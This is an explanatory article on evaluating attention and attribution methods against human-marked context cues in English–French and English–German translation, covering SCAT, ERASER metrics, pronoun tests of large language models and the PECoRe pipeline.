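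Another measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random marked word ranks above a random unmarked one. For the example, it is 0.94. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports average precision as well as the ROC area, because the ROC area can overstate agreement when people mark only a small part of the text. In the example, adding 90 unmarked words at the bottom of the ranking would raise the ROC area to 0.99 and leave average precision at 0.83.

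Sarti and colleagues describe macro F1 as a lower bound for plausibility, because a poor cut-off can lower the score even when the attribution ranks words well. They describe the area under the precision-recall curve as an upper bound, because it shows how the attribution might do with the best cut-off, which is unlikely to be known in practice. They base their main analysis on F1 because selecting words is closer to what annotators do.

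It is safer to read the two figures as a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate than as mathematical bounds. In the example, macro F1 with the top three words selected is 0.87, which is higher than the average precision. If words 3 and 5 exchanged scores, average precision would fall to 0.58, while F1 on cues for the top three would stay at 0.80.

### Unmarked cues and split words

All these measures except "probes needed" penalize the attribution, directly or indirectly, for giving word 5 a high score. But word 5 might be a good cue that the annotator left unmarked, as can happen under SCAT's instructions. If the annotator had also marked word 5, the dot product would be 0.65, the KL divergence 0.53, F1 on cues 0.80 and average precision 1.

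DeYoung and colleagues distinguish between marks that are sufficient to justify an answer and marks that include all the evidence. Most of the original annotations in ERASER were only guaranteed to be sufficient, so the team collected exhaustive marks for parts of several datasets. SCAT has no added set of exhaustive marks.

Translation models read tokens rather than whole words, which also complicates the calculation. Suppose the model splits word 7 into two pieces, each with a score of 0.05. The dot product is still 0.40, but three of the eleven tokens are now marked. The KL divergence is 1.30, the same to two decimal places as uniform attention would give, and average precision drops from 0.83 to 0.52. Mohammed and Niculae avoid this by converting scores to whole words before they calculate the share. Yin and colleagues describe their measures in terms of tokens, from vocabularies of 32,000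 for each language, so a long or rare noun could count several times.

### Baselines

A score means little without knowing what an uninformative attribution would get. For the ten-word example, the baselines are:

| Measure | Example | Uninformative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.40 | 0.20 (uniform weights) |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.61 (uniform weights) |
| Probes needed (lower is better) | 1 | 3.7 (random order) |
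| F1 on cues | 0.50 | 0.20 (two random words) |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.50 (two random words) |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.37 (random order) |

The baselines depend heavily on how long the text is and how much of it people marked. On ERASER's commonsense questions, which average 28 tokens, random scores have an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.594 and attention weights have 0.606. On articles about medical trials, which average 4,761 tokens, random scores have an area of 0.014 and attention weights have 0.506. Attention weights therefore improve on random scores far more on the medical articles, even though their area is lower there.

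Marks in SCAT are sparse too. Yin and colleagues report that uniform attention would have a dot product of 0.04 and a KL divergence of 3.6. They give a single baseline per measure for all three kinds of attention, which is a simplification because encoder self-attention and cross-attention cover the English text, while decoder self-attention covers the French, where the translators placed most of their marks.

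### Choosing the best head

The human marks can influence which attention head a researcher reports. Yin and colleagues give the best score across layers and heads for each kind of attention, so each reported figure is the best of 48 scores, chosen on the same 1,000 examples used to calculate it.

Luck is only a small part of the problem with this many examples. If 48 heads ranked the ten words at random, at least one would almost certainly put a marked word first on any single example. Averaged over 1,000 examples, though, the best head would need about 3.5 probes, compared with 3.7 for a typical one.

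More seriously, an attention head may agree with translators for reasons unrelated to the pronoun. A head that always attends to nouns in the previous sentence would often attend to the antecedent. Picking the best of 48 heads favours such a head, and comparing it with a uniform baseline cannot reveal the problem. A fairer comparison would include simple rules, such as always choosing the nearest noun.

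A user also couldn't count on getting the best score, because a new translation has no marks with which to find the right head. Sarti and colleagues also choose the best head for each dataset, but they call the result a best-case estimate and say that it is not viable in real settings. They also report the average over all heads and layers, which anyone can calculate without marks.

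## How much of a model's attention and attribution falls on the marked words

One can compare a trained model with translators by running it up to the pronoun and adding up its scores for the input words that are known cues. Yin and colleagues did this with attention weights. Mohammed and Niculae used ALTI+, which traces information up through the layers, and later did the same with large language models.

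### Attention in a model trained without marks

Yin and colleagues trained their baseline model on 16 million English–French subtitle examples, without any translators' marks. They then compared its attention for the pronoun with the marks in 1,000 SCAT examples. The table gives the best score of any attention head.

| Attention | Dot product | KL divergence (lower is better) | Probes needed (lower is better) |
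|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 0.61 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Decoder cross-attention | 0.13 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.10 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| Uniform | 0.04 | 3.6 | 12.6 |

One encoder head puts 61% of its attention on marked words, about 15 times as much as uniform attention would. The decoder does far worse, and in its self-attention, which covers the French text, even the best head needs more probes than uniform attention does.

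The encoder head that gives 0.61 of its attention to marked words must put nearly all its attention on them in many examples and almost none in many others. If it typically gave 0.61 to a single marked word, that word would rank first and one probe would find it, yet no encoder head averages fewer than 8.5 probes. If the head gave marked words all its attention in 61% of examples and none in the rest, the first marked word in the remaining examples would have to rank about 20th or lower on average.

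The 0.61 may also reflect which words the encoder is matching. Encoder self-attention covers only the English text, where translators rarely marked anything in the earlier sentences. Most of the English marks are therefore probably in the same sentence as the pronoun, and a head can match them without using the context. Pronouns also make up 2,676 of the roughly 5,700 English marks that Yin and colleagues break down by word class, while nouns make up 1,550. A head that only links pronouns to one another would match many of these marks without attending to "report". These counts cover the whole annotation effort, not just the 1,000 test examples, so this explanation is only a possibility.

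The paper reports only the best head, so we can't tell how the other 47 scored, or whether one head achieved all three scores or three different heads did. If the other 47 were all at the uniform level, the average for encoder self-attention would be about 0.05. Yin and colleagues do say that the good matches come from the top encoder layers, where the position of "report" also carries information from other words.

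A separate experiment tested the model's reliance on the marked words. Yin and colleagues hid parts of the context and repeated the contrastive test on SCAT:

| Hidden from the baseline model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% |
| The marked words | 75.1% |
| A random 10% of context words | 76.0% |
| The English context | 65.5% |
| The French context | 70.6% |
| All context | 65.3% |

Hiding the marked words hurts the baseline hardly more than hiding random ones, and Yin and colleagues take this as further evidence that it does not use the relevant context. That seems too harsh. The uniform dot product of 0.04 implies that marked words make up about 4% of the text, so the random condition hid perhaps twice as many words to produce a similar loss. Each marked word therefore matters more on average. But hiding the marked words removes less than half of what the model gains from context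 (7.4 of 17.2 points), so the model must also use unmarked words, some of which may be good cues.

The attention scores match the marks better in English than in French. This is consistent with the other experiment, in which the model loses more accuracy without the English context than without the French context. Translators, however, relied mostly on the French context.

### What share of the attribution goes to the antecedent

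Mohammed and Niculae asked how much of everything that contributes to a pronoun comes from its antecedent. They trained small transformers on TED talks, from English into German and French, in three designs:

- a sentence-level model, trained without context;
- a concatenation model, which reads up to five earlier sentences in each language together with the current one;
- a multi-encoder model, which has separate encoders for the English context, the current sentence and the translated context, and joins their outputs before the decoder.

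They also gave the sentence-level model context at test time, although it had never seen any in training.

Mohammed and Niculae first tested whether the models respond to context at all. Each model translated TED talks either with the correct context, including its own earlier translations, or with a similar number of random words from its vocabulary. Random words reduced the concatenation model's BLEU score from 23.3 to 20.2 in German and from 35.6 to 27.9 in French. The multi-encoder model scored 23.7 in German and 36.9 in French with either context. They conclude that the concatenation model uses the correct context and the multi-encoder model does not.

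The conclusion about the multi-encoder model is convincing, but the one about the concatenation model needs more support. That model had BLEU scores of 23.4 and 35.8 with no context, slightly better than with the correct context, so the scores show that random words hurt its translations but don't show that correct context improves them. A more sensitive measure, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), compares the probability a model gives to the human translation with and without context, and is positive if context raises it. CXMI was barely above zero with the correct context, at +0.014 in German and +0.006 in French, and was −0.320 with random words in both languages.

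Contrastive tests on pronouns give clearer evidence. Context raised the concatenation model's accuracy from 45% to 58% in German and from 76% to 85% in French. The multi-encoder model stayed at 43% in German and fell from 76% to 75% in French.

For the attributions, Mohammed and Niculae used the German test of Müller and colleagues and the French test from which SCAT was drawn. They kept examples whose antecedent is one to five sentences back, about 9,500 in German and 8,000 in French. Coreference software, which links pronouns to the nouns they refer to, had already labelled the antecedents. The table's second-to-last column shows the antecedent's share divided by the context's share.

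| Model | Antecedent | Whole context | Antecedent's part of the context's share | Contrastive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *German* | | | | |
| Sentence-level, given context | 1.69% | 89.71% | 1.9% | 47% |
| Concatenation | 2.86% | 78.09% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Multi-encoder | 0.07% | 2.36% | 3.0% | 43% |
| *French* | | | | |
| Sentence-level, given context | 3.57% | 84.38% | 4.2% | 81% |
| Concatenation | 2.59% | 76.19% | 3.4% | 85% |
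| Multi-encoder | 0.25% | 3.07% | 8.1% | 75% |

In German, the antecedent's share is about 40 times as large in the concatenation model as in the multi-encoder model. Nearly all of this difference comes from how much the models use the context as a whole. The antecedent's share of what the context receives is similar in both models, and in French it is larger in the multi-encoder model. The multi-encoder model's problem is that it ignores the context almost completely, rather than that it attends to the wrong words in it.

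Mohammed and Niculae's dataset statistics allow a rough estimate of a uniform baseline, which they don't report. Sentences in the German test average 8.5 words, so five earlier sentences in each language, the current English sentence and the start of the German one come to about 100 words. Two of these are the antecedent, one in each language. Uniform attribution would give the antecedent about 2% and the context as a whole nearly 90%. The antecedent's 2.86% is only modestly above the uniform share, even though the antecedent determines the pronoun.

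The same estimate explains the strangest row of the table. The sentence-level model gives 90% of its attribution to the context in the German test, though it was never trained to read context. Its German BLEU score with context is 3.5, so it barely translates. A large context share may reflect only the length of the context. Mohammed and Niculae similarly note that this model has the highest context share in German but is not the best at using the antecedent.

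A model that gives the antecedent a larger share does not always get more pronouns right. In German, the models rank in the same order by antecedent share and by accuracy. In French, however, the sentence-level model gives the antecedent a larger share than the concatenation model does but gets fewer pronouns right. Mohammed and Niculae therefore treat attribution and accuracy as separate dimensions of evaluation. In any case, three models per language are too few to support much of a correlation.

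They also caution that they tried only one kind of multi-encoder model. Versions that combine their encoders in more elaborate ways might use context better.

### Automatic labels in place of translators' marks

Human marks are expensive, and researchers could use labels from coreference software to run the same measurements in other languages. Mohammed and Niculae checked whether the marks and the labels lead to the same conclusions by repeating the French measurement on 5,961 SCAT examples, with the translators' marks as the target.

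| French model | Share on automatic labels | Share on SCAT marks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level, given context | 3.57% | 1.25% |
| Concatenation | 2.59% | 1.03% |
| Multi-encoder | 0.25% | 0.53% |

Automatic labels and human marks put the three models in the same order, and Mohammed and Niculae conclude that automatic labels can be a good alternative. But three models can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would give the same order one time in six. The sizes of the differences do not match. The concatenation model's share is ten times the multi-encoder model's with automatic labels but only twice as large with human marks.

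The comparison also doesn't show whether the software and the translators pick the same words, which would take a direct overlap score, such as the F1 between pairs of SCAT translators. The two target sets probably differ quite often, because software that looks for an antecedent returns "rapport" and never "son", while a translator may mark either. Automatic labels work well for measuring how much a model attends to the antecedent, but they are only a partial substitute for translators' marks on the broader question of whether it attends to what translators find useful.

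### Nine large language models

Mohammed and Niculae (2024) studied the same questions in large language models in *Analyzing Context Utilization of LLMs in Document-Level Translation*. They tested two sizes of Meta's general model Llama-2 and two sizes each of three translation models built on it (TowerBase, TowerInstruct and ALMA). Their 2025 revision, retitled *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, added a ninth model, EuroLLM-9B-Instruct. For comparison, they included a small encoder-decoder model that takes concatenated context as input, again trained on TED talks.

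The researchers measured pronoun accuracy with contrastive tests and with a generative test, in which the model wrote its own translation and they checked whether it contained the right pronoun. Each prompt included five earlier sentences with their human translations.

The best language models translated TED talks better than the encoder-decoder model but did much worse on pronouns. With the correct context, the eight models in the first version wrote the right pronoun in 26% to 36% of the German examples and 30% to 40% of the French ones, while the encoder-decoder model did so in 56% and 65%. Guessing would give 33% and 50%, but the comparison is a little unfair because a model can fail the generative test by leaving the pronoun out, putting it elsewhere in the sentence or producing a bad translation altogether. The general quality scores on these subtitles were low.

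In the most informative experiment, Mohammed and Niculae changed only the antecedent, replacing it with a random word of the same word class but a different gender. For example, "rapport" might become "lettre". French has only two genders, so if a model relied entirely on the antecedent, its accuracy on the original pronoun should fall close to zero.

Generative accuracy fell by only about 4 to 6 points in German and 7 to 10 in French. These drops equal roughly one in seven of the pronouns each model had been getting right in German, and one in four in French. So the antecedent influences these models, but they still get most of those pronouns right after the change.

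Part of the reason may be that other cues also remain in the context. If the experiment replaces only the noun, the articles and adjectives around it keep the old gender, so the context contains conflicting evidence. The encoder-decoder model's German results suggest this could matter a lot. Context raised the model's contrastive accuracy from 46.4% to 60.4%, and changing the antecedent did not change that accuracy. The gain did not depend on the noun, so an attribution score that counts only the noun would miss the words it did depend on.

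The contrastive results for the language models are harder to trust. In French, both ALMA models scored about 10% with the correct context, which means they gave the wrong one of two pronouns the higher probability about nine times out of ten. This looks more like a problem with the scoring or the prompt than a failure to understand context. TowerBase 7B scored 94.5% without context and 88.1% with it. Mohammed and Niculae call these trends surprising and put more weight on the generative scores.

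Mohammed and Niculae also repeated the random-words test. The Tower models translated TED talks almost as well after random words as after the real context, whereas Llama-2 7B's translation quality more or less collapsed. They suggest that the Tower models' robustness may come from a failure to use context properly. It could equally be a strength, since a good translator would also ignore gibberish in front of a sentence. Swapping the antecedent is the better experiment because the random-words test can't distinguish a model that ignores all context from one that ignores only useless context.

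### Attribution in the language models

Mohammed and Niculae computed attributions for five models: the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, TowerBase, TowerInstruct and ALMA, along with EuroLLM. They took 2,000 examples with two sentences of context, supplied the correct translation up to the pronoun and measured what share of the attribution went to the antecedent. They used both input erasure and ALTI-Logit, which traces how much each input word contributes to the model's raw score for the next word.

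The two methods showed similar trends. The antecedent's share was lowest in EuroLLM and TowerInstruct, the two best translators of the five. TowerInstruct gave the largest share to the context as a whole, another case where heavy use of context did not mean heavy use of the relevant word. Mohammed and Niculae found no other clear pattern, and the language models differed far less than their encoder-decoder models did. They suggest that the language models behave alike because their designs are similar.

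Neither attribution nor the antecedent swap shows any language model to be especially good at using the antecedent. Both results lead Mohammed and Niculae to recommend that developers train such models explicitly to use the relevant context.

They agree less well on individual models. TowerInstruct 7B had a low antecedent share. When the antecedent changed, it lost the least accuracy of the four 7B models in German (3.6 points) but the most in French (10.2 points). If a low share meant little reliance on the antecedent, the French loss should have been small too. The differences between models are only a few points, so this is weak evidence against the attributions, though it doesn't support them either.

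### How well current language models do

These models are now old, and so is the finding that language models are poor at pronouns. Maka and colleagues ran the same German and French contrastive tests in 2026 on four small open models, with five earlier sentences in each language:

| Model | German pronouns | French pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 84.8% | 94.6% |
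| Gemma 3 1B | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69.9% | 91.5% |

Even the weakest German score is well above 60%, the best model's score in the study of nine language models. On the French examples, EuroLLM 9B does as well as SCAT's translators, who chose correctly 95.9% of the time on the same examples with the same amount of context.

The improvement may not come entirely from better models. The revised study by Mohammed and Niculae also tested a version of EuroLLM 9B, which was among the language models that wrote the right pronoun no more often than chance. Maka and colleagues used a later release and a different prompt, and they had the model score finished translations rather than write its own. They did not report how often the models in their table write the right pronoun unaided.

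Pronouns are also easier for these models than some other context-sensitive words. English can leave out a verb that German or French has to repeat, as when someone answers "I did" and the translation must say what the person did. On automatically generated tests of this kind, with nine options per example on average, EuroLLM 9B scored 58.1% in German and 69.0% in French. The 1.7B version scored 88.0% and 91.3%.

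Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on DiscEval-MT, the hand-written English–French test. They asked each model to choose between two translations, sometimes with instructions to reason step by step. They developed the prompts on half of the examples and tested on the other half. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 97% of the test examples right for pronouns and 96% for word choice. Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, got 92% on both with its best prompts. The best of the earlier systems that Ataee and colleagues list got 83% for pronouns and 68% for word choice.

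DiscEval-MT has been public since 2018, and some models may have seen it or the subtitle tests in training. Mohammed and Niculae raised this possibility for the models they did not train themselves. Still, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's best models are far stronger. A good language model no longer has serious trouble choosing the right pronoun in a short, clear example.

### Whether anyone has repeated the measurements

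No one appears to have measured how much attribution today's accurate models give to the antecedent. *Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025), a survey of context-aware translation with language models, lists only one study of how the models use context, by Mohammed and Niculae. *Which Tokens Need Context?* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods for analysing context use and names no newer attribution study of language models.

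Their own approach uses word-alignment software on human translations rather than models' internals. It counts how many translated words the software links to each source word, with and without a context sentence. For German pronouns translated into English, the count falls by 13.4% when the previous sentence is added, which suggests that the context takes over part of the pronoun's role. But it also falls by 8.5% when the added sentence comes from a random place in the data. More than half of the apparent effect therefore doesn't depend on the context being relevant, which is a good reason to include a random-context condition in attribution studies too.

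The 2026 study by Maka and colleagues comes closest to a repetition. It recorded the average attention that each head in their four models gives to the antecedent, and used the test sets' automatic labels to identify the antecedent. Raw attention doesn't measure what share of the whole input's contribution comes from the antecedent, and some heads with high attention did not matter for accuracy.

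Step-by-step reasoning is another source of explanations, but nobody seems to have compared it with human marks. For pronouns, Ataee and colleagues prompted the model to find the words in the first English sentence that the pronoun refers to, so the model names an antecedent before it chooses. They scored only the final choice. Sarti and colleagues have already marked the cues in DiscEval-MT, so checking the named words against those marks would take little extra work. The check would measure plausibility, but a model could name the right noun without relying on it.

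## PECoRe: scoring an attribution pipeline from end to end

Yin and colleagues knew in advance which output word to explain, because SCAT labels the pronoun. Mohammed and Niculae likewise ran their models up to a known pronoun. An ordinary translation has no such label. Every word is a separate prediction that one could explain, and the context may matter to only one or two of them.

Sarti and colleagues argue that choosing the word in advance limits what a test can find. In their example, a sentence begins "A report about the Impressionists" and should continue with "has", not "have". Researchers usually check whether the attribution for "has" gives its highest score to "report". But a model could reasonably rely on "A", which also shows that the noun is singular, and the test would then count its attribution as wrong. Dependencies that nobody expected, such as the effect of "report" on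 the later word "writing", go untested.

Fernandes and colleagues looked for output words that depend on context but did not use attributions to trace them to particular context words, while Yin and colleagues traced words they had already picked. PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance) combines these steps by detecting the context-sensitive words in a model's own translation and then attributing each of them to words in the context. This produces pairs of context-sensitive words and their cues. Where human marks exist, one can score the whole process against them, including any mistakes in detection.

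### Detecting context-sensitive words

The model first translates the sentence with its context. In Sarti and colleagues' example, it produces "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?"), with a feminine pronoun. Without the context, the same model produces "Ils sont à l'hôtel?". Comparing the two translations word by word would not work because the pronoun comes second in one and first in the other.

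PECoRe therefore runs the model again without the context but forces it to produce the first translation. At each position, the model receives the words of "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" up to that point, even if it would have written something else, and assigns probabilities to the next word. Every position has two sets of probabilities, $P_{\text{ctx}}$ from the run with context and $P_{\text{no}}$ from the run without. The English sentence and the preceding French words are the same in both runs, so any difference between the two sets comes from the context.

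Sarti and colleagues compare four ways of turning this difference into a score for the word $y_t$. The likelihood ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR}(y_t) = \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{ctx}}(y_t) + P_{\text{no}}(y_t)}$$

which is above 0.5 if the context made the word more likely. P-CXMI (pointwise cross-mutual information) is

$$\text{P-CXMI}(y_t) = -\log\frac{P_{\text{no}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{ctx}}(y_t)} = \log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{no}}(y_t)}$$

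and is positive if the context made the word more likely. It applies to a single word the idea behind CXMI, which Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, introduced for whole datasets.

This is how Fernandes and colleagues define P-CXMI. Sarti and colleagues print the fraction inverted but keep the minus sign, which would give the lowest scores to the words the context supports most. This is almost certainly a misprint, because their method selects words with high scores and P-CXMI does well in their results. Later research also uses the original sign. *A Context-aware Framework for Translation-mediated Conversations* (2024) reports that the translation model TowerChat did better with context when P-CXMI was positive and worse otherwise.

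The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI contain the same information, since one is a function of the other:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{P-CXMI}}}$$

They always rank the words of a translation in the same order and can differ only in which words pass a cut-off.

The KL divergence, which Yin and colleagues used to compare attention with human marks, here compares the two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary $V$:

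$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v \in V} P_{\text{ctx}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no}}(v)}$$

The fourth measure, relative context saliency, is the share of the total attribution that goes to the context, with gradients as the attribution method.

Suppose a model assigns these probabilities at the position of the pronoun:

| | "elles" | "ils" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
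| Without context | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The other words divide their 0.1 in the same way in both runs. For "elles", the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, and P-CXMI is ln(0.7 / 0.2) = 1.25 nats. With the misprinted sign it would be −1.25. The KL divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} = 0.88 - 0.25 = 0.63$$

nats, and the other words add nothing because their probabilities stay the same.

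The KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether the context made the word more likely. If the context lowers the probability of "elles" from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises that of "ils" from 0.1 to 0.4, the model may still write "elles", with a P-CXMI of −0.47 and a KL divergence of 0.32. The KL divergence correctly reflects that the context changed the prediction, but not that the model wrote "elles" in spite of the context.

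PECoRe then selects words with the one-standard-deviation cut-off. Because this cut-off is relative, it tends to select at least one word even when the context hardly matters, and one very high score can raise it enough to exclude other words.

Forcing the translation also means PECoRe detects direct effects of the context but mostly leaves out their consequences. In one of Sarti and colleagues' examples, a model translates "goods" as "marchandises" without context and as "biens" with it. "Marchandises" is feminine and "biens" masculine, so a later participle changes from "taxées" to "taxés". PECoRe selects "biens" but not "taxés", because when the model reaches the participle, "biens" already precedes it in both runs and determines the ending.

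### Tracing each word to its cues

The second step looks for the context words that led the model to write "elles". The alternative comes from the run without context, where the model continues "Sont-" with "ils", so nobody has to write the wrong version in advance, as they would for a contrastive test.

Sarti and colleagues then calculate a contrastive gradient norm for each context word $c$:

$$a_c = \left\lVert \nabla_c\, f(P_{\text{ctx}}, P_{\text{no}}) \right\rVert$$

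The function $f$ measures the difference between the two runs, and its gradient shows how sensitive this difference is to small changes in the vector for $c$. The two versions of $f$ tested are the difference in the word's probability and the KL divergence.

As printed, the first version uses $f = P_{\text{ctx}}(y_t) - P_{\text{no}}(y_t)$, whose gradient does not compare "elles" with "ils". The second probability comes from a run without the context, so changes to the context words cannot affect it and its gradient is zero. Only the ordinary gradient for "elles" remains. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which adapts PECoRe to question answering. They take both probabilities from the run with context, which in this example gives $P_{\text{ctx}}(\text{elles}) - P_{\text{ctx}}(\text{ils})$,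 so the gradient reflects the choice between the two pronouns.

The KL version makes the comparison automatically. Since $P_{\text{no}}$ does not depend on the context and probabilities always sum to one, its gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_c D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v \in V} \log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no}}(v)}\;\nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(v)$$

Each vocabulary item counts according to how far the context raised or lowered its probability. In the invented example, the logarithm is 1.25 for "elles", −1.25 for "ils" and zero for everything else, so

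$$\nabla_c D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 1.25\;\nabla_c\big(P_{\text{ctx}}(\text{elles}) - P_{\text{ctx}}(\text{ils})\big)$$

A context word therefore gets a high score if it strongly affects the choice between the two pronouns. Taking the length of the gradient removes the sign, so a word that pulls the model towards "ils" can score as high as one that pulls it towards "elles".

For comparison, Sarti and colleagues also use attention weights as attributions, either averaged over all heads and layers or taken from the best head for each dataset. They use the same cut-off for every method to decide which context words count as cues.

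The whole procedure takes fairly little computation. Qi and colleagues calculate that the gradient version needs two forward passes through the model, plus one backward pass for each word selected in the first step.

### Correct, and correct because of the context

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on English–French translation with three models: OpusMT Small, OpusMT Large and the larger, multilingual mBART-50. They trained each model further on 242,000 examples with zero to four preceding sentences as context, and then on about 11,000 examples from SCAT. Including examples without context was important because PECoRe has to run the model without it. If a model had been trained only with context, its predictions might change just because the input was unlike its training data.

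They counted a translation as correct if it contained the labelled pronoun or word. They then had the models translate the same sentences without context to find which translations were correct only with it. The table gives the share of correct translations and, after the slash, the share that were correct only with context.

| Model | SCAT+ | DiscEval-MT, pronouns | DiscEval-MT, word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
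| OpusMT Small | 81% / 59% | 60% / 24% | 36% / 7% |
| OpusMT Large | 83% / 58% | 68% / 31% | 38% / 10% |
| mBART-50 | 82% / 55% | 64% / 29% | 30% / 7% |

OpusMT Large translates 83% of the SCAT+ pronouns correctly, 58% only when it has the context and 25% with or without it. On DiscEval-MT, it would get more than half of its correct pronouns and nearly three quarters of its correct word choices right without the context. Sarti and colleagues explain these cases by the models' defaults, such as using masculine pronouns or a word's most frequent meaning.

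Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on the context. Sarti and colleagues also trained a version of OpusMT Large that uses only the English context. Like the version with context in both languages, it translates 83% of the SCAT+ pronouns correctly, but it gets only 41% of the pronouns right thanks to the context, 17 points fewer than the other version.

This comparison directly measures reliance on the context as a whole, but it cannot show whether the model used the antecedent or some other word. It also misses cases where the context made the right word more likely but the model would have chosen it anyway.

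To evaluate the first step, Sarti and colleagues concentrate on the translations that were correct only with context, because the others may contain nothing for PECoRe to find. Some of these subsets are very small. Of the 200 word-choice examples in DiscEval-MT, the subset includes about 20 (10%) for OpusMT Large and about 14 (7%) for each of the other models.

### Comparing the detected words with the labels

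The labels for context-sensitive words are on human translations, but PECoRe is meant to explain what a model wrote. Sarti and colleagues therefore let the models translate freely and used word-alignment software to transfer the labels to the models' translations. They say this is a good approximation but doesn't always label the right word. They chose not to force the models to produce the human translations because earlier research had shown that text a model would not have written can distort its predictions.

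This is a problem when the model's translation is wrong. If the human translation has "elle" and the model wrote "il", the software will probably transfer the label to "il". The context words that humans marked then explain a word the model did not choose. This could affect up to 17% of the SCAT+ examples for OpusMT Large and 62% of the word-choice examples.

In all datasets, the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI agreed well with the labels on translations that were correct only with context. Both did worse on the full datasets, especially for word choice. KL divergence matched or beat them, which suggests that changes in the probabilities of words the model did not choose also help to reveal context-sensitive words. Sarti and colleagues report the agreement scores (macro F1) only as box plots, which show the order of the methods but not the exact gaps between them.

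Relative context saliency did poorly. A model can use the context throughout a sentence, for example to stay on topic, without the context determining any particular word.

### Context effects that nobody had labelled

Some of the words PECoRe detected depended on the context but were counted as errors. French has a formal "you" ("vous") and an informal one ("tu" or "toi"), and a translation has to use them consistently. In one SCAT+ example, a character threatens someone in lines translated with "tu". The next line, "Now it is with you as well", ends in French with "toi". PECoRe selected "toi", which counted as an error because SCAT+ labels only gendered pronouns. In another example, a speaker who has just greeted "Dr. Owens" says "your chest", and PECoRe selected the formal "votre".

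Sarti and colleagues therefore call their scores for the first step a lower bound. This is reasonable, but they do not say how many of the apparent errors were real context effects. To find out, someone would have to label every context-sensitive word in a sample of translations.

Another, more basic reason not to treat disagreement with the labels as an error is that the first step measures how the model's predictions change when the context is removed. If the probabilities at "toi" change a lot, the context affected that prediction, whatever the annotators labelled. The agreement score shows whether the model responds to context where people expect it to.

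Sarti and colleagues include a stranger example with their code. The context is about a stolen cow, and the sentence to translate is "Sadly, we could not foresee it would disappear." With mBART-50, PECoRe selected the "n'" in "nous n'avons pas pu". The model had written it with a curly apostrophe, as it had several times when translating the context, but used a straight one when it had no context. The word had a KL divergence of 3.505 and raised the cut-off to 1.08. PECoRe did not select the pronoun "elle", although its antecedent, "vache" ("cow"), was in the French context.

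OpusMT Small translated the same sentence with "il". Here PECoRe did select the pronoun and traced it to "cow" and "animal". The code page describes this as correct, but only "animal", which is masculine in French, is a good reason for "il", because "vache" (cow) is feminine. The model also wrote "il" without the context. The pronoun's KL divergence was 0.412, above this sentence's cut-off of 0.14 but far below the 1.08 in the mBART-50 example. The context changed the pronoun's probability but not the choice of pronoun, so the result doesn't show that the model wrote "il" because of "cow" and "animal".

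### From labelled words to detected words

Sarti and colleagues evaluated the second step twice, using macro F1 against the marked cues. They first applied the attribution methods to words they specified, as in earlier studies, and then to the words they had selected using KL divergence.

Agreement with the translators' marks fell when the methods worked from detected words. It fell more for SCAT+ and the DiscEval-MT pronouns than for word choice. Both pronoun sets resemble the SCAT examples in the models' training data. Sarti and colleagues conclude that the usual tests may overestimate how plausible a model's attributions are on text like its training data.

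Part of the drop may come from missing labels. Attributing "toi" to an earlier "tu" is sensible, but it cannot match marks that translators made to explain a gendered pronoun. The end-to-end score therefore reflects gaps in the annotation as well as mistakes in detection and attribution, and the results do not show how much each contributes.

In the first version of their paper (2023), Sarti and colleagues report that one attention head had the highest agreement with the marked cues when the context-sensitive words were given. Its agreement fell the most when PECoRe selected those words itself. They suggest that heads may have specialised in linking pronouns to nouns during training and then failed on other kinds of context-sensitive word. A head that links pronouns to their antecedents would do well if the only words tested were "il" and "elle", but it may still point to a noun when PECoRe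 also selects "toi".

The head was chosen for its agreement with the same marks, which also gives it an advantage in the first evaluation. That advantage does not extend to detected words that nobody had labelled. The gradient methods were not chosen this way, and their scores fell less. In the first version of the paper, Sarti and colleagues call the KL gradient the most robust choice, but the final version rates the two gradient methods equally. Results varied widely between examples for every method.

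Every method also found the cues more easily in the models that used only English context. Sarti and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble using long contexts. But the two groups of models are not fully comparable, because a model without French context can match only the English marks, which are rare in SCAT's earlier sentences.

### Two faults in ordinary text

PECoRe can produce its pairs without human marks, so Sarti and colleagues also ran it on English Wikipedia passages from the translation benchmark Flores-101. They used KL divergence for both steps, with the stricter cut-off of two standard deviations.

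One passage describes a rugby tournament. The first sentence says the games started at "10:00 am", and a later one says South Africa had "a comfortable 26-00 win against Zambia". Without context, mBART-50 translates the score as "26". With context, it writes "26:00", as if the score were a time. PECoRe traces "26:00" to the "10:00" in the context, so the model seems to have copied the format of the earlier number.

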